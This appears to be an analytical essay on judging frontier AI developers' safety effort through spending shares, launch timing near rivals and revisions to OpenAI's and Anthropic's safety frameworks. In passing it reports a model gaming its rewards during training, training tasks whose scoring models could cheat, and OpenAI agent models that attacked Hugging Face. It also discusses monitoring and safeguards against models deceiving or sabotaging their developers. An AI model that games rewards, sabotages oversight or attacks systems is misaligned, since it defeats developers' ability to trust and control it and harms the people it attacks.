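Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $200 million while its total spending rises from $1 billion to $5 billion. Safety spending has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen from 10% to 4%, so the company is likely to cite the amount and its critics the share. To keep the share at 10%, the company would have had to spend $500 million on safety.

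Which of them is right depends on how much more safety work the larger operation needs. Let that need grow in proportion to total spending raised to a power β. If β is 0, the need stays the same however large the company becomes, and if β is 1, it grows exactly as fast as spending. When total spending rises fivefold and safety spending doubles, the amount of safety work done relative to the amount needed changes by a factor of

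2 ÷ 5^β.

The developer's coverage of its safety needs doubles if β = 0 and falls to 40% of its earlier level if β = 1. Coverage stays the same at about β = 0.43, because 5^0.43 is roughly 2. If safety needs grow only with the square root of total spending (β = 0.5), coverage falls by just 11%.

Some safety work has a low β. Once experts have written questions to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they can reuse them on a model that cost ten times as much to train. Running the test on the larger model costs more, but the experts don't need ten times as many questions. For this kind of work, the absolute amount of effort is a better measure than the share, at least until models can do things that the old questions don't cover.

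The computing power needed for monitoring grows roughly in proportion to the work monitored (β is close to 1). In August, Constantin (2026) reported a figure from OpenAI that its safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing use (*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that overhead applies to the monitored work, every 100 units of work need another 20 for monitoring, so monitoring takes about 17% of the total. This 17% is not the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to safety, because the company also uses computing power for other safety work, and the monitoring may cover only part of its operations.

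Anthropic's experience in 2026 also suggests that some safety needs grow with the company. It wrote that it was adding infrastructure so fast that security had to scale with it. In the same months, Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, faster than its reviewers could vet them. Total effort could have risen throughout that period while reviewers fell further behind. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month so that staff could catch up.

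Safety's share of computing power also depends on which total it is measured against. Most safety research competes for chips with other research, but serving customers also takes chips. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for research, including ten for safety, and another 100 to serve customers. Safety gets 10% of research computing and 5% of the total. If customers' use grows to 300 units, safety still gets 10% of research computing but only 2.5% of the total. That share fell because the product became popular, and research has as much computing power as before. Research computing is therefore the better base for judging how a company weighs safety against building stronger models. Total computing is more relevant to monitoring, because customers' use needs to be monitored too.

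### What counts as safety work

A safety share also depends on where the company draws the line around safety, and several large activities sit on that line.

To train models to follow instructions, developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. OpenAI listed this method among its current alignment techniques in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's survey treats it as immediate product safety. It teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that people will pay for, so a company with no interest in safety would do most of it anyway.

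Stronger security also serves two purposes, since it can stop criminals or governments from stealing a dangerous model and it protects trade secrets and customers' data. When the Future of Life Institute asked about safety research, Meta included its AI security team in its answer. Anthropic's 150 engineers worked partly on reliability, which customers would demand of any software company. Content moderation, the removal of abusive or illegal material, protects users from harm, but a company can have thousands of moderators without ever testing whether its model can hack a power station.

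Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers, can serve both safety and capability. Researchers hope to use it to detect hidden aims, and the Future of Life Institute classes it as longer-term safety research, but engineers who understand why a model fails at a task can also use that knowledge to make it more capable. Anthropic's repair of its training environments was similarly mixed. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from scoring that a model could cheat to broken tasks. Repairing them made models less likely to learn cheating and probably more capable.

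The shares of staff and computing power that go to safety become harder to interpret when AI agents do safety research. OpenAI's original plan for Superalignment was to build an automated researcher about as good as a human and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Suppose ten of a company's twenty safety researchers leave, and the other ten direct AI agents that do the missing work. The staff share halves and the computing share rises, but the amount of safety research stays the same. It is also debatable whether building such an agent counts as safety work, since it could probably speed up research on making models more powerful too.

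Some precautions don't count toward any of the three shares. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model had begun to game its rewards. That computing time had gone toward building a stronger model, so it wouldn't count as safety work, even though Anthropic gave up the result for safety's sake. A month-long freeze also slows progress without adding to the safety budget. A developer that often stops or delays work may therefore have a lower safety share than one that never does.

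Because so many activities are borderline, a company can double its reported safety share by changing labels. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 do safety research and 50 protect its computer systems, and it reports a safety share of 5%. The next year it merges the two groups into a "safety and security" division and reports 10%, although nobody has changed jobs and no model gets an extra test. The company may have chosen the new name sincerely, but a rule requiring every developer to spend at least 10% on safety would give companies a strong reason to adopt it.

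If monitoring counted toward OpenAI's computing pledge and total capacity were twenty times the 2023 level, as in the invented example above, the company could supply 20% of its 2023 capacity each year by monitoring work that uses 5% of its current capacity. It wouldn't need to do any of the superintelligence research for which it announced the pledge.

### What a change in the share can reveal

A fall in safety's share of resources is weak evidence of corner-cutting, because it also happens at careful companies. A developer may buy more chips to keep up with a rival, which lowers safety's share even if its safety teams keep everything they had. In that case competition has caused the fall, but not necessarily a shortfall in safety work.

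Suppose, with invented figures, that safety's share of resources falls at 90% of the companies that cut corners and at 75% of those that don't, because all of them are growing quickly. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so if outsiders start from a 20% probability of corner-cutting, a falling share raises it only to about 23%. A cut in the absolute amount of safety work at a growing company is harder to explain innocently. If 30% of corner-cutting companies make such a cut and only 5% of the others do, the ratio is 6 and the probability rises from 20% to 60%. Efficiency gains could still account for some of these cuts, especially where AI agents take over work from people.

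A rising share can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's product teams paused most new features while its product engineers worked on security, so the share of staff working on safety would have been unusually high in May 2026 if it included security staff. By August, it would probably have dropped steeply as engineers returned to their normal jobs on schedule. A yearly average would smooth out these changes, but it would also hide a brief cut made to meet a launch date.

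Comparisons between companies are weaker still. Suppose Company A counts so many borderline activities that its published share is always twice the true one, while Company B counts strictly. If A reports 8% and B reports 5%, A appears more committed, though its true share is only 4%. If A reports 6% the next year, its true share has fallen to 3%. Outsiders can tell that A's share has shrunk by a quarter even if they don't know how generously it counts.

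That inference fails if the work that only a broad definition counts as safety grows at a different rate from the rest. If Company A includes security and doubles its security staff after an attack, its published safety share can rise while safety research shrinks. Outsiders therefore need separate figures for the main components, and figures under both the old and new definitions whenever a company changes its definition. Differences between businesses also distort comparisons. A company that runs social networks has moderators whom a specialist AI developer doesn't need, and engineers at a small developer may do safety work without having a safety job title. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI by June 2026. That is a serious finding about how the company organises its work, but outsiders can't conclude that its safety share is zero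 without knowing what its other engineers do.

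## Launches timed around competitors' releases

Outsiders can see when a developer launches a model, even if its safety budget is private. Launches by two developers in the same week, which journalists often treat as a sign of a race, can come about in different ways. A developer sometimes holds back a finished model until a rival is about to get attention, sometimes brings a planned launch forward, and sometimes keeps to a date although its tests are unfinished. Holding back a finished model doesn't shorten testing, so only the other two can involve cutting corners.

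Outsiders can't tell from a launch date alone whether a developer cut testing short to beat a competitor. Suppose a rival has announced an event for 12 June and a developer launches its model on 11 June. The developer may have finished testing on 1 June and waited ten days. It may have planned to test until 20 June and cut nine days of testing to launch first. Or it may have chosen 11 June months earlier, received the final model late, and launched with a week of tests still to run.

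Outsiders can learn more from a launch's timing if they know how early the developer heard about the rival's plans. A developer that answers a surprise launch on the same day must already have had the model, prices and announcement ready, so it had probably finished most of its tests too. If the rival announced a conference months ahead, the developer could have built its whole schedule around that date, even if that left too little time for the tests.

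### GPT-4o and Google's conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, I/O. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that OpenAI knew Google would preview a similar model there and chose the date to draw attention away from it. One anonymous source said that teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. The safety teams asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change.

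The Washington Post's account of tests squeezed into one week, reprinted in the Sun Journal, includes some details in OpenAI's favour. In April, a representative of the testing team agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. The results could still have changed which version OpenAI launched, though not the launch date.

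The representative said the team had finished the testing, but a source told Kahn and colleagues that it was not entirely finished or verified by launch. The same source said a researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's risk threshold for persuasion. OpenAI blamed the higher result on a flaw in the later tests. It also said only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

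According to the reporting, OpenAI chose the date because of a rival and kept it despite a request for more time. There is no sign that it moved the launch up from a later date. If the sources are right, competition shortened the testing. It is less certain that the testing fell short of OpenAI's own standard, because it is disputed whether the team finished.

### GPT-5.2 and the code red

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red". He told staff to improve ChatGPT and put off other work, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. It had released GPT-5.1 97 days after GPT-5.

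BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date forward because of pressure from competitors. Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* reports that The Verge's sources expected a launch on 9 December and described the model as ready.

OpenAI disputed this. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Max Schwarzer, who led the team that refines models after their initial training, said OpenAI had discussed that specific week "many months ago", VentureBeat reports. A dated internal schedule would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published one.

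Business customers had tried GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have completed it before the code red, as Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. That makes it less likely that OpenAI built the model in a hurry, but customers such as Zoom and Shopify were checking whether it was useful, not whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Garner, in *When Speed Beats Perfection*, relays a claim that some employees wanted more time and that managers overruled them. Garner's account is secondhand, but the claim would be important evidence if a named employee or a document confirmed it.

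The phrase "code red" proves little by itself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had used it before to focus staff on one goal. OpenAI also did not rush every release that month. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that the company postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode" from December to the following quarter while it worked on identifying teenagers.

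### The clusters of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) calls them "dueling models", but there is no good public evidence that either company changed its release date. Apollo had not finished testing Opus 4.6 when Anthropic released it, and critics said OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own rules required. Nobody has shown that either problem was linked to the other company's launch.

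Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* presents Astra's release as part of the race with Anthropic. But the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса*, reports that OpenAI had temporarily held the model back to strengthen its security and monitoring. Such a delay is evidence against a rushed launch, though OpenAI may still have picked the final day with Anthropic in mind.

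A staged release like Astra's also makes the launch date less clear. On 3 September only a limited group of organisations got access, and paying ChatGPT users got it some days later. This approach lets a developer announce a model around the same time as a rival's and keep working on safeguards before most customers can use it.

Later launches came just as close together. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced models again on 22 September. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the 12th, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th, and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th.

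Even these dates are not all certain. *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on 2 November, reported that Carbon had retaken first place among AI models a few days earlier. If this is right, Carbon came out more than a week before Fable 5.2, not one day after it.

| Launches | Gap | Evidence that a date moved | Evidence of unfinished safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024; Google I/O, 14 May | 1 day | None; sources say OpenAI chose the date because of Google | One source says so; the testing team disagrees |
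| Gemini 3, November 2025; GPT-5.2, 11 December | Over 3 weeks | The Verge says it moved earlier; OpenAI denies it | Secondhand claim that staff wanted more time |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Same day | None | Apollo's open question; dispute over OpenAI's safeguards |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026; GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 2 days | Astra moved later | None tied to the date |
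| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026; Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | 1 day | None | None |

### How often chance alone produces a cluster

Companies that ignore each other will still sometimes launch at the same time. Suppose a developer's rivals together launch a model once every 10 days on average, independently of the developer and of one another. If the developer picks a date at random, a window of that day and the days on either side contains 0.3 rival launches on average. The chance of at least one is

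1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%.

About one launch in four would therefore fall within a day of a rival's by coincidence. A developer with 12 launches in a year would average three of these. It would have five or more in about 18% of years, and seven or more in about 2%.

The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models released by four companies between January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and seven from Meta. OpenAI's three rivals released 30 models in those 322 days, or one every 10.7 days. At that rate, any one OpenAI launch has about a 24% chance of nearly coinciding with a rival's.

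The chance of a near-coincidence was much higher in the autumn, at 47%, because OpenAI's rivals released nine models between 7 October and 18 November, about one every five days. These figures are somewhat too high because companies often release several models on one day, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. But they also ignore weekends, which makes them too low for a midweek launch. If rivals launch only on working days and still average one launch per 10 calendar days, a Wednesday launch has a 34% chance of a near-coincidence, compared with 26% in the simple calculation.

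The width of the window matters even more. If rivals launch once every 10 days on average, a launch has about a 10% chance of falling on the same day as a rival's, a 39% chance of falling within two days of one, and a 78% chance of falling within a week. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 came out "just one week" after Anthropic's latest model, but at that rate most launches would fall that close to a rival's. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra launched two days apart, so a one-day window excludes them. An outsider who widened the window to include them after seeing the dates would be more likely to count coincidences.

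### Shuffling the dates

A permutation test can check whether OpenAI times its launches around rivals' without assuming that launches happen at a steady rate. An outsider would first count how many OpenAI launches fall within one day of a rival's. A computer would then keep the rivals' dates fixed, move each OpenAI launch to a random working day in the same quarter, and count again, repeating this thousands of times. If only 2% of the shuffled calendars have at least as many launches that close to a rival's as the real calendar does, chance is an unlikely explanation.

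Shuffling launch dates within each quarter keeps the number of launches per quarter the same. Otherwise, a busy autumn for the whole industry would look like companies reacting to one another.

A small invented example shows how much data the test needs. A quarter has 60 working days, and 18 of them are within a day of a rival's launch. The developer launches four models on different days, three of them among those 18. If the launch dates were shuffled at random, three or more would fall on those days about 7.7% of the time, so one such quarter isn't convincing. If the same thing happened four quarters in a row, the probability would fall below one in a thousand.

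The cases above cannot serve as the sample, because they attracted attention partly for how close together the launches were. The test needs every launch, including those in weeks when no competitor released anything. GovAI's dataset of 375 releases by four American companies from June 2018 to May 2026 is a suitable starting point.

GovAI, a research organisation, built the dataset for a different purpose: to find out how often companies delay models in the European Union and the UK, and whether regulation causes the delays. It found 68 cases of models that arrived late or not at all. It tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine mainly to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product. The work has not gone through formal peer review.

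An outsider would use each model's first public release date anywhere, because a late European launch is weak evidence of when the company chose to unveil the model, and count variants released together as one launch. The outsider would also have to add xAI and the Chinese developers, and extend the list past May 2026 to cover the September and November clusters. GovAI's notes on causes could help identify launches that a company timed around something other than a rival.

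Even a clear result would show only that a company times its launches around its rivals' launches, which it could do by holding back finished models. To find corner-cutting, outsiders would have to check whether launches close to a rival's had shorter testing windows. The count also doesn't show which company reacted to the other. Counting only launches that come shortly after a rival's would help with surprise releases, but it would miss GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched before Google's event.

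### Faster schedules

Release frequency is a separate measure, because a company can launch more often without timing its launches around competitors' releases. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Part of the fall comes from new developers entering the market, but individual companies also sped up. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years.

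His list is incomplete. He writes that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since April 2025, but it had released Muse Spark in 2026.

More frequent releases may simply be smaller. Segreto argues that developers stopped saving improvements for one annual flagship and began shipping partial upgrades. Google released three versions of Gemini Flash in about six weeks, on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, according to AI Central's *Convergent Evolution*. A developer that tests four small releases for three weeks each does the same total amount of testing as if it had tested one large release for 12 weeks.

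Launches can be close together even when each model took a long time to develop. Simo told reporters that OpenAI works on several models at once. If three teams each need 90 days to develop a model and start 30 days apart, they can launch a model every 30 days without shortening any tests.

Small updates can add up to a large, poorly tested change. Suppose a developer fully tests one model and then releases four updates, each scoring five points higher than the last on a test of hacking ability. Each update looks minor if the developer compares it only with the version before it. But the fourth scores 20 points above the fully tested model, so the total change since that model is the better guide to how much testing an update needs.

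Faster schedules also make coincidences more common. A random date had about an 8% chance of falling within a day of a flagship launch at the industry's 2023 pace, and has a 31% chance at the 2026 pace. Clusters of launches could therefore become more common only because there are more releases.

### What else sets a date

Companies launch products around conferences because reporters and customers are already paying attention, so two companies may choose the same week to reach the same audience. The GPT-4o launch is more informative than most because sources said OpenAI chose the day to upstage Google.

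Financial events can also make it hard to tell why a company launched when it did. In the week of 16 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, Anthropic completed its stock-market listing and Nvidia reported its quarterly results, according to *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), from the Japanese newsletter FORSMILE. An outsider could read the launches as an attempt to distract Anthropic's new investors, as a contest between OpenAI and Google, or as neither.

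The need to attract investors can also hurry a launch when no rival is releasing anything. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman pushed o1 out in September 2024 largely to convince potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Many of Murati's teams reportedly thought the model was not ready. OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, who said the release had involved rigorous evaluations. If the source is right, competition hurried the launch because OpenAI had to look ahead of its rivals to raise money, and counting launches close to rivals' release dates would miss this.

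Developers that receive a new generation of chips in the same month may start large training runs at about the same time and finish them in the same season. This could plausibly explain why some launches cluster loosely in time. Training and testing times vary by weeks, however, so chip deliveries can't easily explain two launches on the same day. Comparing the actual launch dates with dates shuffled within each quarter controls for part of the effect of chip deliveries.

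A company whose model has leaked may launch early to control the announcement, or wait until the excitement fades. A leak can also give rivals time to react. At the start of November 2026, a user's account records showed GPT-6.2 Astra already handling about a fifth of that account's traffic, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI launched the model about two weeks later, so a rival that noticed the leak had time to prepare a response.

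Governments have recently begun to influence launch dates directly. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government asked it to, and officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic's Invasion of Slack*. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July 2026, one day after the reported launch of Grok 4.5. A permutation test would count these launches as close together even if OpenAI was only waiting for officials.

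A government can also interrupt a release after launch. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, days after releasing them, because a US order barred foreign nationals from using them. Fixed review periods would themselves make launches cluster. If two developers submit models on 1 and 3 March and each waits 30 days, they will launch on 31 March and 2 April, even if neither knows about the other's plans.

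## Changed commitments and internal messages that name competition

Outsiders can rarely tell from a launch date whether a company was reacting to a rival, to investors or to officials. Sometimes the company states its reason, either publicly when it revises its safety framework or privately in messages that later leak. Unlike testing times, report dates and budgets, these documents can reveal both a shortfall and a motive, though few do. A company may cite its rivals when it loosens a promise it has never had to keep, or break a promise without mentioning rivals.

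### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had two danger levels. Models at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level also need them during development. But in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line.

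OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions under which OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

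The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But every developer can reason this way. Suppose, on an invented scale, that five developers have safeguards at level 10 and one drops to 4. If the other four had OpenAI's clause, they could all drop to 5, and if the first then fell to 2, they could follow it to 3. Each would remain more careful than the worst developer, but there would be no fixed minimum. The main limit is OpenAI's own judgment that overall risk won't rise.

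Because OpenAI must acknowledge any adjustment, outsiders should be able to see when it uses the clause. Rivals can also affect its decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it has no separate duty to announce that it judged its safeguards sufficient because a rival's were weak.

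### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, interprets this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic now lists some measures it will take whatever its rivals do, and presents the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

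An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still present in July's version 3.4, keeps a commitment to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, defined for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race where even one competitor with such a model can't make that argument.

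Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on what it expected rivals to do.

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave reasons other than competition. The company said that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which rules out a strong argument that they are safe but doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory studies, it said, take so long that stronger models exist by the time the studies finish. It also said that government action had been slow and that one company could probably not meet the highest security requirements alone. City AM's headline, *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, gives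 only one motive.

The argument against a lone pause depends on a comparison. Let *a* be the risk that Anthropic's own model would add, and let *b* be the extra risk that arises elsewhere because Anthropic has fallen behind. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if

*b* > *a*.

If, hypothetically, *a* were 2 percentage points and *b* were 1, pausing would still lower the total risk by 1 percentage point. *a* is larger for more dangerous models, so the argument is weakest for the models that a pause pledge is meant to cover. The length of the pause also matters, because a company falls less far behind in a month than in a year.

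Williams and Freund add that a pause would be a credible sign of danger and might push others to act, which would make *b* smaller. Still, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The 2024 version broadened the exception to cases where a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. So Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could loosen because of rivals, as OpenAI still does. It now starts from looser requirements and tightens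 them if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

The written policies don't directly determine what either company does. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it paused the general release of new advanced models that November. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September and said that doing so hurt its competitive position. Competition puts a company that pauses alone at a disadvantage, but these companies could still choose to pause.

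### Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" and said it was unclear who at the company could stop a release independently of its executives.

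The institute wrote that some of the four companies had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do, but its summary doesn't identify them, quote the old and new wording, or give Google's and Meta's reasons. The summary is therefore much weaker evidence of Google's and Meta's motives than Anthropic's published explanation is of its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anyone relying on the finding should check it against the companies' frameworks.

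### How to compare two versions

To check how a company's safety commitments have changed, an outsider can list every duty in the older framework, including who must act, what triggers the duty and the deadline. They then look for each duty in the newer version and mark it as kept, weakened, made conditional on what rivals do, or removed. A separate column should record whether the company followed each duty while it was in force.

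| Earlier duty | Later version | Mark | Was the earlier duty followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: evaluate models every three months | 2024: every six months | Weakened | Three days late in one case, by its own account |
| Anthropic, 2025: "ASL-3" protections against chemical and biological misuse | 2026: the same or stronger | Kept | In place since May 2025, by its own account |
| Anthropic, 2025: no training or release without adequate safeguards | 2026: a duty to delay in two situations | Made conditional on rivals | Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels |
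| Anthropic, 2025: a written safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | 2026: a recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold | Removed | Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold |
| OpenAI, before April 2025: track persuasion as a severe risk | 2025: handled outside the framework | Removed | Disputed for GPT-4o |

Anthropic itself reported the late evaluation, along with others that did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It said the three extra days had improved the tests, and that the three-month schedule had led teams to test often instead of well. A weaker commitment can lead to better testing, so the marks track a company's promises and do not measure how safe its models are.

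The timing of the safety case deserves a closer look. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one. It may have done so because the old threshold was too vague to apply, as it argued, or because the old threshold was about to become burdensome. An outsider who compares only the wording would miss the timing, so the list should include the date of each change and the models the company was about to release.

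A duty may also move to another document. OpenAI took persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework, written for its legal obligations, covers "harmful manipulation". An outsider should search the company's other policies before marking a duty as removed. They should also list new duties, so that the comparison doesn't record only removals. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, added a public risk report every three to six months that also covers some internal models.

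Counting the marks would be misleading, because one conditional pause pledge can matter more than ten unchanged rules about paperwork. Outsiders should also judge each model release by the version of the policy in force when the company decided on the release. Otherwise a developer could miss its own standard in March, lower the standard in April, and appear to have met it all along. Companies sometimes publish a redline, a copy with the changes marked, which makes versions easier to compare. Anthropic's policy page has redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but none for 3.0, the rewrite that changed the most.

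### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerns whether OpenAI followed a duty, not whether it changed one. OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model. But The Midas Project said OpenAI had left out safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

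OpenAI argued in its defence that only models with long-range autonomy need these safeguards, and both sides can cite the framework's wording. In the table of requirements, models at the High level for cybersecurity need misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", and that column doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI relies on the phrase "in conjunction with", which appears in a separate column describing the risk.

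Other passages fit OpenAI's reading better. The framework lists a lack of autonomous ability as one possible argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. But that argument is meant to show that the safeguards are sufficient, so it doesn't clearly excuse OpenAI from the requirement. The Midas Project's reading of the table is more natural, but it must also show that OpenAI used the model on a large scale internally, which outsiders can't observe.

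Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, rejected OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of completing tasks independently.

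Under SB 53, a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument came up again in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's view that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and should have had the missing safeguards. It reported no official finding on the February complaint. The July attack involved newer models, so it can't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

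Some experts also told Nolan that the July models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had. Part of the definition of Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's Johnston conceded that the attack might not meet that requirement.

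OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that it was still rewriting the document in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model and linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI had not met its own expectation, but it had not breached a duty, and it had meanwhile paused much of the work on Astra until that work met stricter security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes".

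Even if the Midas Project is right about GPT-5.3-Codex, its complaint contains little evidence about OpenAI's motive. OpenAI defended its reading of the safeguard rule and did not invoke the exception that applies when rivals are careless. Outsiders would need to see OpenAI's internal discussions to learn why it released the model when it did.

### The e-mails in the New York Times

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times published an account of such discussions, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

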